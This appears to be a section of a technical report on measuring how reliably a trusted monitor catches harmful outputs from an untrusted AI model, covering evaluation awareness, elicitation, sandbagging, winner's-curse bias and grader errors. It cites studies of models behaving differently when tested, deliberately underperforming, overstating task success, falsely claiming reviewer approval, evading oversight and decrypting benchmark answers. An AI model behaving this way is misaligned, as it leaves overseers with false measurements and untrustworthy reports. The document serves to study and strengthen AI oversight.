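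Williams and colleagues measured awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They gave finished transcripts to a separate copy of the model and asked it whether each was real or a test. They also searched the model's written reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test, and for any reasoning about how people were overseeing or grading it.

| Measure | Real traffic | Simulated traffic | Traditional tests |
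|---|---|---|---|
| Detector classes transcript as a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 0–26.8% |
| Reasoning about oversight or grading | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76.0% |

GPT-5.2 can thus barely distinguish replayed conversations from real ones, but it easily distinguishes traditional tests from real conversations. Several of the alignment tests had a 100% detection rate even though the model's reasoning never mentioned a test. The absence of such a mention therefore does not show that the model failed to recognize the test.

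The detector also did much the same job as a trusted monitor, since both read transcripts from another model. It relied largely on obvious formatting cues, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file called solution.py. A monitor could respond to the same cues and give a test transcript a high suspicion score partly because it looks staged. The test would then underestimate how often harmful outputs get past the monitor, and this could happen even with outputs that testers wrote by hand.

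The developer can check whether the testers' format itself triggers flags by giving the monitor harmless transcripts in that format. Suppose the monitor flags 20% of these, compared with 1% of ordinary traffic. If format and content trigger flags independently, a measured miss rate of 5% would rise to about 0.05/0.80, or 6.3%, without the format's effect. The correction would be larger if the format mainly raised the scores of subtle outputs that would otherwise fall just below the threshold.

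More recent models often show awareness in tests, although the published figures come from different measures and do not form a single trend:

- cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, quotes Anthropic's system card (the safety report that accompanies a release) for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of its automated audit transcripts, readings of the model's internal activity linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice. The figures for three earlier models were 36%, 35% and 32%.
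- The evaluator Apollo Research found stated awareness in 16% of samples from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, down from 43% for a version of GPT-5.5, according to the news site Forkast.
- Neo Research, a safety lab in Singapore, gave the Chinese model Kimi K2.6 a score of 60% for evaluation awareness, as Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, reports.
- Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 states such awareness significantly more often than earlier models did.

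The fall from 43% to 16% could mean that GPT-5.6 Sol recognises fewer tests, or only that it mentions them less. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) gives a reason to take the second possibility seriously. In six open models, the researchers found an internal signal that separated test prompts from real ones better than chance, yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign of awareness. Across prompts, the correlation between the signal and stated awareness was below 0.19, though the signal was rough, so measurement error may explain part of the disagreement. The paper also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model so often said it was being tested that the tests had become unreliable.

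Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at UK AISI (2026) tracked the properties that make it possible to catch a model misbehaving, and conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of these are weakening, some faster than they had expected. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, reporting on the same research in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), adds that models sometimes behave differently depending on whether someone is monitoring them.

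### Whether awareness changes behaviour

Even high awareness of being tested would not bias the results if the model behaved the same way without it. cheema objects that the Mythos 5.2 system card gives neither the direction nor the size of the effect on behavior, so readers can't use the 43% figure to adjust the other results.

In some experiments, models behave better when they are aware of being tested. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk by an Apollo Research researcher, describes experiments in which suppressing this awareness increased covert harmful behaviour and adding awareness reduced it. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, tested Claude Fable 5.2 in a set-up that tempts models to cheat. When the prompt began with a line identifying the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, cheating fell from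 34% to 7%, compared with a fall from 57% to 53% for the earlier Fable 5.1. These are quick results from one set-up, which peralice chose because it had been the most revealing in earlier work, so the drop from 34% to 7% may overstate the usual effect.

Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found a gap in the opposite direction. All six models they studied, acting as agents, responded worse to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in tests than in comparable real situations. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did. The correct purpose and an incorrect one moved the results in opposite directions. The gaps were widest for the models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly.

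These findings can be reconciled. The line that peralice added told the model both that it was being tested and that the test was about behaviour, which is close to naming the test's purpose. A model that works out that a test is about honesty can behave honestly just during the test. If it mistakes the same test for a measure of coding speed, it may ignore a warning that it would heed in real work. Awareness of being tested can therefore make a model's behaviour look better or worse than it would be in deployment, and a developer cannot tell which from the rate of awareness alone. Awareness can also inflate capability scores. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports that the model recognised a web-search test and decrypted its answers.

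A developer can measure how knowing a test's purpose affects the untrusted model by running the same test with and without a line that correctly states that purpose, assigning runs to the two versions at random. If the model produces fewer or clumsier harmful outputs with the line, then knowing the purpose matters, and the results without the line are suspect to the extent that the model guessed the purpose. Comparing runs in which the model mentioned a test with those in which it did not is easier but less reliable, because the runs that prompt such remarks may be the more artificial ones.

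### From ordinary misbehaviour to deliberate harm

Williams and colleagues forecast behaviours that models show unprompted and fairly often in ordinary chats, whereas a monitoring estimate concerns deliberate harm, which past traffic may not contain. Their method also predicts how often a behaviour occurs, so its nearest counterpart in the worked example is the number of attempts, not the miss rate m. A developer therefore shouldn't use the study's median error, a factor of 1.5, to put the true miss rate between 3.3% and 7.5%.

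More replays would not necessarily close the gap. OpenAI says the method cannot be expected to measure behaviour rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. A new model may also receive tools and permissions that no earlier model had, so old conversations would not contain the opportunities it would exploit. The study also regenerates only one reply at a time. Early experiments with several turns brought no meaningful improvement, so one reply was enough for the study's 20 categories, but this approach could miss a plan in which each step looks innocent.

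Real traffic contains some conduct that a monitor should catch. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe cases of agents overstating their success in about 2% of them and evading oversight in about 2%, or roughly 170 sessions for each behaviour. Some agents falsely claimed that a reviewer had approved their work. Each behaviour occurred in nearly as many sessions as there are outputs in the worked example (200), and nobody had to stage them. These sessions would be good additions to a monitoring test, though an agent that hides a failed task may not behave like one that sets out to do damage.

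A developer can also insert testers' harmful outputs into real jobs. Testers would take the opening steps of recent jobs, write a harmful next step for each, and give the result to the monitor with the same context it would have in deployment. The tasks, files and user requests would be real, and only the harmful step would be artificial. The method suits outputs that testers write themselves. If they instead tell the untrusted model to write the harmful step, the instruction reveals to the model that it is being tested, however realistic the rest of the job is.

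The developer would still lack the most valuable part of the OpenAI study, the comparison after release. Williams and colleagues could run their graders on GPT-5.4's real replies and learn that their estimate of 1.7 should have been 35.2. A developer cannot correct a 5% miss rate this way, because the harmful outputs it would need to count are the ones the monitor did not flag.

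## Whether the test draws out the model's full ability

A test can match deployment in every task, tool and file and still give a miss rate that is too low. The 5% in the worked example comes from 200 outputs, and it depends on the skill and time the testers put into writing them. If the untrusted model could write harmful outputs that are harder to spot, the true miss rate is higher. This error always makes the estimate too low, and it can't be detected from the 200 results.

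The same holds for any test in which people try to make a model misbehave. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, argues that the harm rate from such a test depends on the model and also on how the testers brought out the behaviour, how they scored it, what threat they had in mind and how they sampled, so the rate can change while the model stays the same.

The way testers count attempts can greatly change the measured success rate. An earlier team judged one response to each of 160 supposedly harmful requests and reported that a small Llama 2 model complied 31% of the time. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) drew 50 responses to each of the same requests, counted a success if at least one complied, and found a rate of 83%. The two teams used different judges, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but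 most of the gap probably comes from the counting.

A result also applies only to the part of the system that the testers tested. Anthropic corrected its April report on Claude Mythos Preview, *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), three days after publishing it. The changelog explains that testers had tried to defeat one key component of the monitoring system, not the full system.

### What elicitation adds

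To draw out a model's full ability, testers can fine-tune it (train it further on examples of the task), write better prompts, give it tools, allow it more attempts, or let it use more computing power on each attempt. In a monitoring test, full ability matters whenever the untrusted model writes the harmful outputs or helps the testers write them. It matters less for the monitor, because a poor prompt that makes the monitor miss harmful outputs it could have caught will do the same in deployment, so the measured rate will be correct.

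In its *2025 pilot risk report* (2025), which covers Claude Opus 4, Anthropic says it lacks high confidence in the elicitation behind its tests of the model's ability to commit sabotage. Studies of ordinary tasks give an idea of how much ability a test can miss.

In the most systematic study, UK AISI's *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 on five sets of difficult tasks. They allowed each run 5 to 30 million tokens, far more than published tests typically allow, and let the model submit up to 999 answers. In half of the runs, they told the model whether each answer was right. The table gives the average gains in percentage points.

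| Task set | Larger token budget | Repeated answers | Ten short runs instead of one long one |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 11.7 | 6.4 | 2.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 11.9 | 17.3 | 18.9 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 0.3 | 14.2 | 28.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 0.3 | 14.4 | 2.8 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 1.3 | 10.4 | 6.3 |

The first column compares the study's budget with the usual published one. The last column keeps the total number of tokens fixed and counts a task as solved if any of the ten runs solves it. The gains overlap, so they do not add up across a row, and the FrontierMath figures come from only 12 tasks. No single method works best everywhere. For example, a tester who had tried only larger budgets on the medical questions would have wrongly concluded that the models were already showing their full ability.

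A model's test score also depends on its tools and the software around it, which developers call a scaffold. The scaffold controls what the model sees, which commands it can run and when it checks its work. *ReCreate* (2026) compares five scaffolds for GPT-4o on 300 software problems. The model solved 147 problems with the best scaffold and 184 with at least one of the five, but only 52 with every one. A 2025 forecast cited in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) puts Claude Sonnet 3.5 at 33% on another software benchmark with little elicitation and 62.2% with a lot. Both models are old, and newer ones may depend less on the scaffold.

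Further improvement can take little compute. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, raised an agent's score on a set of security exercises by more than 40% relative to its starting score, using computation equivalent to running one high-end chip for eight hours.

Before releasing its open model gpt-oss, OpenAI used fine-tuning to estimate the worst case. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology, using web browsing, and in cybersecurity, using coding exercises. The fine-tuned model still did worse than OpenAI o3, which the company had already placed below its "High" risk level in both fields. This result contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

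None of these studies measured a monitor's miss rate, and a ten-point gain in mathematics doesn't tell us how much m would change. But they do show that a first attempt at a test often leaves out much of what a model can do, and this is probably also true of tests of writing harmful outputs.

### Plotting results against effort

McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting results as a curve, because one test at one level of effort cannot show how much of the model's ability it missed. The curve plots the score against effort, with effort on a logarithmic scale, so each step to the right multiplies effort by the same factor. If the curve is still rising at the right-hand edge, more effort would have produced a higher score.

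To judge whether a curve has flattened, they compare the score y at the largest budget tested with the score at half that budget:

g = [y(cap) − y(cap/2)] / log₁₀ 2

Growth counts as weak if g, the gain per tenfold increase in effort, is below one percentage point. By this rule, all six models were still improving on TerminalBench at 10 million tokens, though the gain over the usual budget was small. On a set of security exercises, all ten models tested were still improving at 50 million tokens.

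A developer can draw the same kind of curve for a monitor, with the testers' hours on the horizontal axis and the measured miss rate on the vertical one. In the worked example, say that the testers spent an hour on each of the 200 outputs, and that the monitor missed 7 of another 200 (3.5%) on which they had spent half an hour each. Then

g = (5.0 − 3.5) / 0.301 ≈ 5 points per tenfold increase

If the line stayed straight, ten hours per output would give a miss rate of about 10%. With c = 0.95 and r = 0.90, the slip rate would be 23.1% instead of 18.8%.

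The difference between 7 misses and 10 is hard to distinguish from random error. The typical random error in the difference is about 2 points, which becomes 6.7 points in g after dividing by 0.301, so the curve could just as well be flat. Reducing the error in g to one point would take about 9,000 outputs at each level. Comparing levels a factor of ten apart takes far fewer outputs, and 200 at each level give an error of 2 points or less. But this comparison averages the slope over a wide range and may hide a curve that flattens near the end. McFadyen and colleagues had less of this problem because they read every point of a curve off the same runs.

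Their one-point rule also suits benchmark scores better than miss rates, because one point is a small change to a score of 60% but a fifth of a 5% miss rate.

A flat curve can have causes other than the model's limits. A cap on the number of steps or a time limit will flatten it. On four of the five task sets, more than nine in ten runs without feedback ended because the model kept giving the same answer, before it ran out of tokens. A different prompt or scaffold might have led it to try something else. When human testers run out of ideas, their curve will flatten too, regardless of what the model might have tried next. Two models reached a plateau on a long simulated network break-in, probably because one was too weak to get further at any budget and the other had already completed most of the steps.

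The effort put into drawing out a model's ability should also increase with each new generation of models. UK AISI finds that tests with fixed computing budgets underestimate newer models the most, because these models make better use of extra computing power. If a developer uses the same test for years to keep its figures comparable, its estimates may become increasingly over-optimistic.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, acknowledges that there will always be some way to improve a model's score, and leaves open how much elicitation is appropriate. It mentions putting in more effort than a malicious user would, but considers this likely too conservative. In trusted monitoring, the effort to compare against is the untrusted model's own, which makes the minimum easier to set. For example, if the deployed model can use 10 million tokens on a job,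 a test that stops at one million does not cover what the model could do in deployment.

Whatever the developer chooses, it should report the test conditions alongside the result. For example, UK AISI estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at security tasks that take human experts 16 minutes. It states that this estimate depends on the test set-up, a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, and the tasks being similar to those in its test suite. It also says that the token limit leads to underestimates of what frontier models can do. In the worked example, the developer could report "a 5% miss rate on outputs that our testers spent an hour each writing".

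### Deliberate underperformance

A model may also hold back on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. It might do this because it recognises a test or because it learned in training to hide an ability. If the monitor would miss 15% of a sandbagging model's best harmful outputs but misses only 5% of those the model writes for the test, the true slip rate is 27.3%, and the test underestimates it as 18.8%.

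Sandbagging could also undermine the choice of monitor. Developers trust a weak model partly because tests show that it is weak. A model that deliberately did badly on those tests would look more trustworthy than it is.

A model's answers alone are poor evidence of sandbagging. Clinical psychologists use two-choice questions to test for faked memory loss. Someone who does not know the answers will get about half of them right, so a much lower score means that the person knows the answers and is avoiding them. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) reports that this test did not work on small language models instructed to do badly, because they tended to favour certain answer positions instead of avoiding the correct answer.

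The most demanding trial of detection so far also went badly. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team trained five models, two of which underperformed on some tests, and a second team tried to identify those two. After 160 hours of work with transcripts, prompts and readings of the models' internal activity, the second team classified only one of the five models correctly. It missed one of the sandbagging models and wrongly flagged all three honest ones. After another 80 hours, in which it could also train the models, it classified two correctly, slightly fewer than the 2.5 expected on average from coin flips.

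Reversing sandbagging proved much easier than detecting it. Training on a single correct demonstration of the test task restored the full performance of both sandbagging models. It sometimes improved the honest models too, so the second team could not treat an improvement as proof of sandbagging. That uncertainty hardly matters for an estimate of m, because the developer wants the model's full ability in the test and doesn't need to know why part of it was missing.

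Other work supports fine-tuning, with reservations:

- Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration Hacking*, found that reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts, could fail to recover an ability that they had trained a model to withhold. Fine-tuning on good examples recovered it quickly.
- *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) describes a method that changes a model's internal activity directly. It recovered at least 90% of the hidden ability in eleven models, but only 44% in one that another team had trained.
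- Ryd, Bartsch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision*, studied the harder case in which the supervisor is less capable than the model. Neither fine-tuning nor reinforcement learning was reliable alone. Training worked only if the model could not tell it from deployment, since otherwise the model could perform well in training and go back to sandbagging afterwards.

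The last case is closest to a monitoring test. Fine-tuning needs good examples, and a developer may have no harmful outputs as subtle as the untrusted model's best. Ryd and colleagues also used short, single-step tasks, as The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally playing dumb* points out. Longer tasks offer more ways to fail unnoticed. In most of this research, the researchers trained the models to underperform. Taylor and colleagues warn that it may be easier to draw out the full abilities of such models than those of a model that sandbags without being deliberately trained to.

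Developers have reported little sandbagging in practice. A system card covering Claude Mythos 5.1 says that Anthropic's monitoring found no instances. How much this is worth depends on how likely the monitoring was to find one. Kaur expresses the evidence in a clean result as a ratio:

(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)

Here q₁ is the chance that the procedure finds something if the problem exists, and q₀ is the chance that it does so if the problem does not. Suppose a developer starts with a 10% belief that its model sandbags and uses a check that never raises a false alarm. If the check would catch sandbagging nine times in ten, a clean result lowers the belief to 1.1%. If it would catch sandbagging one time in ten, the belief falls only to 9.1%. When q₁ and q₀ are equal, a clean result does not change the belief. The auditing game gives no reason to assume that q₁ is high for a capable model.

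### When testers have more help than the model would

Many tests give testers knowledge or freedom that the deployed model would lack. Testers may know exactly how the monitor works, or learn after each attempt whether it raised a flag. They may also have unlimited time and no real work to finish alongside the harmful step. Each advantage tends to make the measured miss rate higher than the rate in deployment, which is a pessimistic error.

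In the UK AISI study, letting the model answer repeatedly on Humanity's Last Exam added 25.2 points if it learned whether each answer was right, and 9.3 points if it did not. McFadyen and colleagues consider such feedback realistic where the model could check its own work anyway, for instance by running code, and less so for open-ended expert questions. Their scoring is also generous, because it counts a run as a success if any of its answers was right, even when the model later replaced that answer with a wrong one. Counting only the first or last answer lowered the results on most of the task sets.

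Counting the best of many tries raises a miss rate especially sharply. If testers wrote 50 versions of every harmful output and counted a miss whenever at least one stayed below the threshold, a monitor with a 5% miss rate per version would appear to miss 92% of outputs, assuming that the versions succeed or fail independently. To get the same result in deployment, the model would have to send all 50 versions, and the monitor would flag about 47 of them. The developer would also count repeated attempts twice, because it already includes them when it calculates the chance that at least one of n outputs gets through.

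Developers sometimes call a miss rate from well-equipped testers an upper bound on the miss rate in deployment. This is justified if the testers could do everything the model could do in deployment, were at least as good at it, and searched at least as hard, and if the tasks and the information the monitor receives match deployment. The bound still needs an allowance for random error.

Testers who have read the monitor's instructions but program less well than the untrusted model may still write clumsier outputs than it would. Suppose the true miss rate is 8%, the testers' extra knowledge raises the measured rate by 4 points, and their weaker programming lowers it by 7. The test gives 5%, which a developer who considers only the testers' extra knowledge would mistake for an overestimate. It would be more accurate to report that the test was generous in the knowledge it gave testers but of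 unknown strength in other respects.

A developer can measure how much the extra help raises the miss rate by running the test with and without it. The shortfall in skill has no equally direct measure, and the best available evidence is whether the miss rate rises when the testers are stronger or have help from a stronger model.

### The worst of ten approaches

Testers usually try several approaches, and a cautious developer reports the one the monitor handled worst, since a deliberately harmful model might choose it. Selecting the worst result introduces its own statistical error.

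Suppose testers try ten approaches 100 times each, and the monitor's true miss rate is 5% for all of them. By luck, it will miss, say, three attempts with one approach and seven with another. The highest of the ten measured rates will average about 8.6%, and it will be 8% or more in roughly three out of four such tests. A developer who put 8.6% into the formula would get a slip rate of 21.9% instead of 18.8%, even though all ten approaches are equally effective.

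Economists call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the prize's value. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) describes classroom auctions of a jar worth $8.00, in which the average winning bid was $10.01. *Valuing Winners* (2026) explains the mathematics for experiments. Taking the maximum favors results that errors have pushed up, so on average the highest estimate is at least as large as the highest true value.

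The bias grows with the number of approaches and shrinks with the number of tries per approach. With 50 equally good approaches, the highest measured rate would average about 10.5%, while with ten approaches and 1,000 tries each, it would average only about 6.1%. A monitor can therefore look worse simply because the testers tried more approaches.

Retesting removes the error. The developer picks the approach with the highest measured rate, has the testers use it to write a new batch of outputs, and reports only that batch's result. Luck in the first round does not affect the second, so the new estimate will average 5%. The new batch must consist of real outputs that the monitor actually scores. According to *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026), holding back part of the data does not reliably remove the bias when a statistical model predicts the outcomes.

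Retesting just one approach leaves a smaller risk, which is that another approach may be worse. If one approach has a true miss rate of 8% and the other nine have 5%, at least one of the nine will match or exceed its measured rate in the first round about 62% of the time. Retesting the top three or four is more likely to include the worst one. Choosing the highest of those results brings back a little of the original bias, but a larger second batch keeps it small.

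### Approaches that nobody tried

The retest gives an accurate miss rate for an approach that the testers found, but the untrusted model might find a better one. If an eleventh approach had a miss rate of 20%, the true slip rate for a model that used it would be 31.6%. Correcting the winner's curse would then have moved the estimate of m from 8.6% to 5%, further from the true value. The correction is still right, because the inflation came from luck and had nothing to do with the missing approach, but it removes an error that had partly offset the optimistic one.

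Statistics offers partial help. Software testers face a similar question when they decide how long to keep looking for bugs, and *STADS* (2018) treats it as a problem of discovering species. A biologist who keeps catching new species has probably not found them all. The Good–Turing estimator puts the chance that the next observation belongs to a new kind at roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of observations.

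In the worked example, suppose that the monitor's 10 misses fall into seven kinds, five of which occurred only once. The estimated chance that the next output is a miss of a new kind is then 5/200, or 2.5%. Since the monitor misses 5% of outputs overall, about half of the misses in a further batch would be of kinds the testers had not seen, so they should keep looking.

The estimate depends on how the developer sorts misses into kinds, and broad categories make the search look more complete. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026), which applies the method to deployed machine-learning systems, also has to choose what counts as a species. A more serious limitation is that the estimate assumes the search will continue in the same way. The guarantee in *STADS* covers only errors within the search space of the program that generates the test inputs. If every kind of miss had turned up several times, the developer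 would know that these testers, using these methods, had little left to find, but the untrusted model may work differently.

A second team that works separately and with different tools is a better check. If most of the harmful outputs it gets past the monitor are of kinds the first team never found, neither team has come close to the worst case. Heavy overlap is weaker evidence that they have come close, because the two teams may have had the same training and thought of the same things.

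## Mistakes by graders and human reviewers

The 5% miss rate is correct only if all 200 of the testers' outputs were harmful. A grader has to decide whether each output is harmful and will sometimes be wrong. In deployment, reviewers make a similar judgement about the outputs the monitor flags, and they can be wrong too.

### Wrong labels in the test

Suppose that 40 of the 200 outputs would have done no harm. For example, a script meant to wipe a company's backups might wipe nothing because a folder name is misspelt, or a back door might be hidden in code that never runs. Such outputs can still look malicious, so suppose the monitor flagged all 40. The test then wrongly counts them as catches. The monitor missed 10 of the 160 outputs that were really harmful, so the true miss rate is 10/160, or 6.25%. With c = 0.95 and r = 0.90, the slip rate is 19.8% instead of 18.8%.

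The estimated miss rate is too high if harmless outputs wrongly labelled as harmful are among the misses. If just four of the 200 outputs were harmless and the monitor let all four through, the true miss rate is 6/196, or 3.1%, rather than 10/200, or 5%. Wrong labels leave the estimate unchanged only if the monitor passes mislabelled outputs as often as the rest.

A developer disappointed by a result will probably recheck whether the 10 misses were really harmful. Rechecking only the misses can never raise the miss rate, because any harmless outputs among the catches stay in the count. A fair check covers all 10 misses and a random sample of the 190 catches. If 40 of the catches are harmless, a sample of 50 will contain about ten of them, enough to reveal the mislabeling.

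The same labels can distort the reviewer catch rate. In the worked example, reviewers stopped 171 of the 190 flagged outputs and cleared 19. If 10 of those 19 were among the 40 harmless outputs, the reviewers were right to clear them. They then stopped 141 of the 150 flagged outputs that were harmful, so r is 94%, not 90%. Correcting both rates gives a slip rate of 16.3%, lower than the original figure, whereas correcting only the miss rate would have raised the estimate.

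A grader can determine whether some outputs are harmful by running them in a closed environment, for example to see whether a script deletes backups, but no such test exists for a research summary that leaves out an awkward result.

### Borderline harm

Graders also disagree about what counts as harm. If an agent switches off a security check to make a program run, one grader may call it sabotage and another a careless shortcut. Accidental flaws are common, which makes the two hard to tell apart. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites a finding that 45% of code samples written by AI models failed security tests. Accidental flaws belong in the count if the developer wants to make a claim about damage from any cause, but not if the claim is only about deliberate harm.

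Suppose two graders label the 200 outputs separately and disagree about 30, including 6 of the 10 misses. If the developer counts only the outputs that both call harmful, the miss rate is 4/170, or 2.4%. If it counts every output that either grader calls harmful, the rate is 5%. Disputed outputs will often be overrepresented among the misses, since mild or ambiguous harm is harder for the monitor to detect. Dropping them produces cleaner labels but tends to make the monitor look better than it is, because it removes hard cases. The developer can report both figures, or have a third person settle disputes using a rule written before anyone sees the suspicion scores.

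A grader's standard can also drift. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which people sorted items into categories without learning whether they were right. As one category became rarer, people began to put items into it that they would earlier have left out. A grader who reads thousands of harmless outputs might similarly start to call milder ones harmful. Giving the grader some early outputs again, without saying so, would show whether this has happened.

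### Correcting for a grader's known errors

A developer that wants to label many thousands of outputs will probably use a model as the grader and have people check a small part of its work. Two numbers describe the grader's accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of harmful outputs that it labels harmful, and specificity is the share of harmless outputs that it labels harmless.

Let θ be the true share of harmful outputs in some collection, and p the share that the grader calls harmful. The grader's positive verdicts include harmful outputs that it recognises and harmless ones that it gets wrong:

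p = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for θ gives

θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to AI models that grade other models' answers. The paper treats human labels as the truth and assumes that people either agree or settle disagreements by a fixed procedure, so the correction does not address outputs whose harmfulness is borderline.

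The direction of the uncorrected error depends on how common harmful outputs are. When they are rare, the grader's false alarms outnumber the harmful outputs it misses and p is too high, while the reverse happens when they are common. For a grader with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity, Lee and colleagues calculate that the error changes direction when 75% of outputs are harmful. With the same sensitivity and 99.8% specificity, their formula gives about 2%.

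### An audit of unflagged outputs

The correction matters most when a developer looks for misses in real traffic. Suppose that it draws 10,000 outputs at random from those the monitor did not flag, and that a grader calls 30 of them, or 0.3%, harmful. The grader's sensitivity is 90% and its specificity is 99.8%. Then

θ = (0.003 + 0.998 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.998 − 1) = 0.001 / 0.898 ≈ 0.0011

or about 0.11%. Roughly 20 of the 30 were false alarms. The other ten were harmful, and the grader overlooked about one more.

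A small change in specificity has a large effect on this result:

| Specificity | False alarms expected in the sample | Corrected share of harmful outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0.33% |
| 99.9% | 10 | 0.22% |
| 99.8% | 20 | 0.11% |
| 99.7% | 30 | 0% |

At a specificity of 99.6%, the formula gives a negative number, which analysts usually report as zero. To tell these rows apart, the developer has to know the specificity to within less than 0.1 percentage points. Even 8,000 correctly labelled harmless outputs would leave a typical random error of 0.05 percentage points. Lee and colleagues derive a rule for dividing a labelling budget between the two kinds of output. Under that rule, the developer would label about 47 harmless outputs for each harmful one.

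In the worked example, where the untrusted model makes only five harmful attempts a month, the audit would be almost useless without a correction. The sample of 10,000 would very probably contain no harmful outputs, yet the grader would still report about 20. Scaling that up to the 990,000 unflagged outputs would give an estimate of nearly 2,000 misses a month.

Having people read only the 30 outputs that the grader called harmful takes much less work. If they find that ten really are harmful, the developer no longer needs to know the grader's specificity. It divides ten by the sensitivity of 0.90, and then by 10,000, and again gets 0.11%. The main remaining source of error is the sensitivity. If the grader recognises only half of the harmful outputs that the monitor missed, the true share is 0.2%. This is quite possible, because the grader may miss these outputs for the same reasons the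 monitor did.

### When correction is worth the cost

Lee and colleagues tested the correction on Chatbot Arena, where users vote on which of two models gave the better answer. They treated the votes as the truth, had GPT-4.1-mini judge the same pairs, and used a tenth of the pairs to measure its accuracy. The raw verdicts gave biased win rates for all six models, and the correction brought the average bias close to zero. The 95% confidence intervals contained the true rate in 95% to 99% of trials, but were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

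Developers can also make an estimate directly from human labels, without a grader. For each of seven AI judges on Chatbot Arena, the team calculated that this would have given less random error than using the same number of labels to correct the judge's estimate. On an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough that the corrected estimate had less random error. In the audit above, the corrected estimate would have more than twice the variance of the human estimate, because the grader's false alarms outnumber the harmful outputs. A developer would do better to use the grader to find suspicious outputs for people to read than to rely on its corrected totals.

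The denominator of the correction, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. Any error in p or in the specificity grows by a factor of roughly 1/J, so a grader with J = 0.2 turns an error of one percentage point into an error of five. When harm is rare, the estimate can still be far off even if J is high. The grader in the audit has a J of 0.898, but an error of 0.1 percentage points in its specificity is enough to reduce the estimate to zero or double it.

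Prediction-powered inference is an alternative that avoids dividing by J. The grader labels a large collection of outputs, and people label a random sample of it. The developer then corrects the grader's overall figure by the average difference between the two sets of labels in that sample. Suppose the grader calls 0.3% of all unflagged outputs harmful, and for every 10,000 outputs that people also read, the grader calls 30 harmful and people call 11 harmful. The corrected figure is 0.3% minus 0.19 percentage points, or 0.11%. A refinement called PPI++ gives the grader less weight when its labels are less informative, so a poor grader neither improves nor worsens the estimate much.

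The two methods fail under different conditions. Lee and colleagues show that prediction-powered inference can be biased when the share of harmful outputs differs between the labelled part and the rest, which would happen if the developer had added testers' outputs to the labelled part. The Rogan–Gladen correction still works in that case, provided that the grader's accuracy on harmful outputs and its accuracy on harmless outputs are each the same in both parts.

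### Reusing a grader's accuracy on another model

Measuring a grader once and reusing the result for every later model can cause serious errors, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows. The study compared two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, on MMLU-Pro benchmark questions with known correct answers. Two larger models, Mistral Large and Gemma 4, judged whether each answer was right.

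On the biology questions, Gemma 3 was in fact 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. The estimates of that lead, in points, were as follows:

| Method | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | +4.8 |
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Rogan–Gladen, one accuracy measurement for both models | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate measurements | −0.2 | −6.6 |
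| PPI++, separate measurements | +14.9 | +13.7 |

The judge's raw verdicts put the wrong model ahead. Correcting them with one measurement of the judge's accuracy, shared by both models, made the error much larger, and the 95% intervals excluded zero, so the wrong result appeared statistically significant. With a separate measurement for each model, the intervals no longer excluded zero, but the Rogan–Gladen intervals ran from below −60 points to above +30. The PPI++ estimate favored the right model, but the size of the difference was off by a factor of about three.

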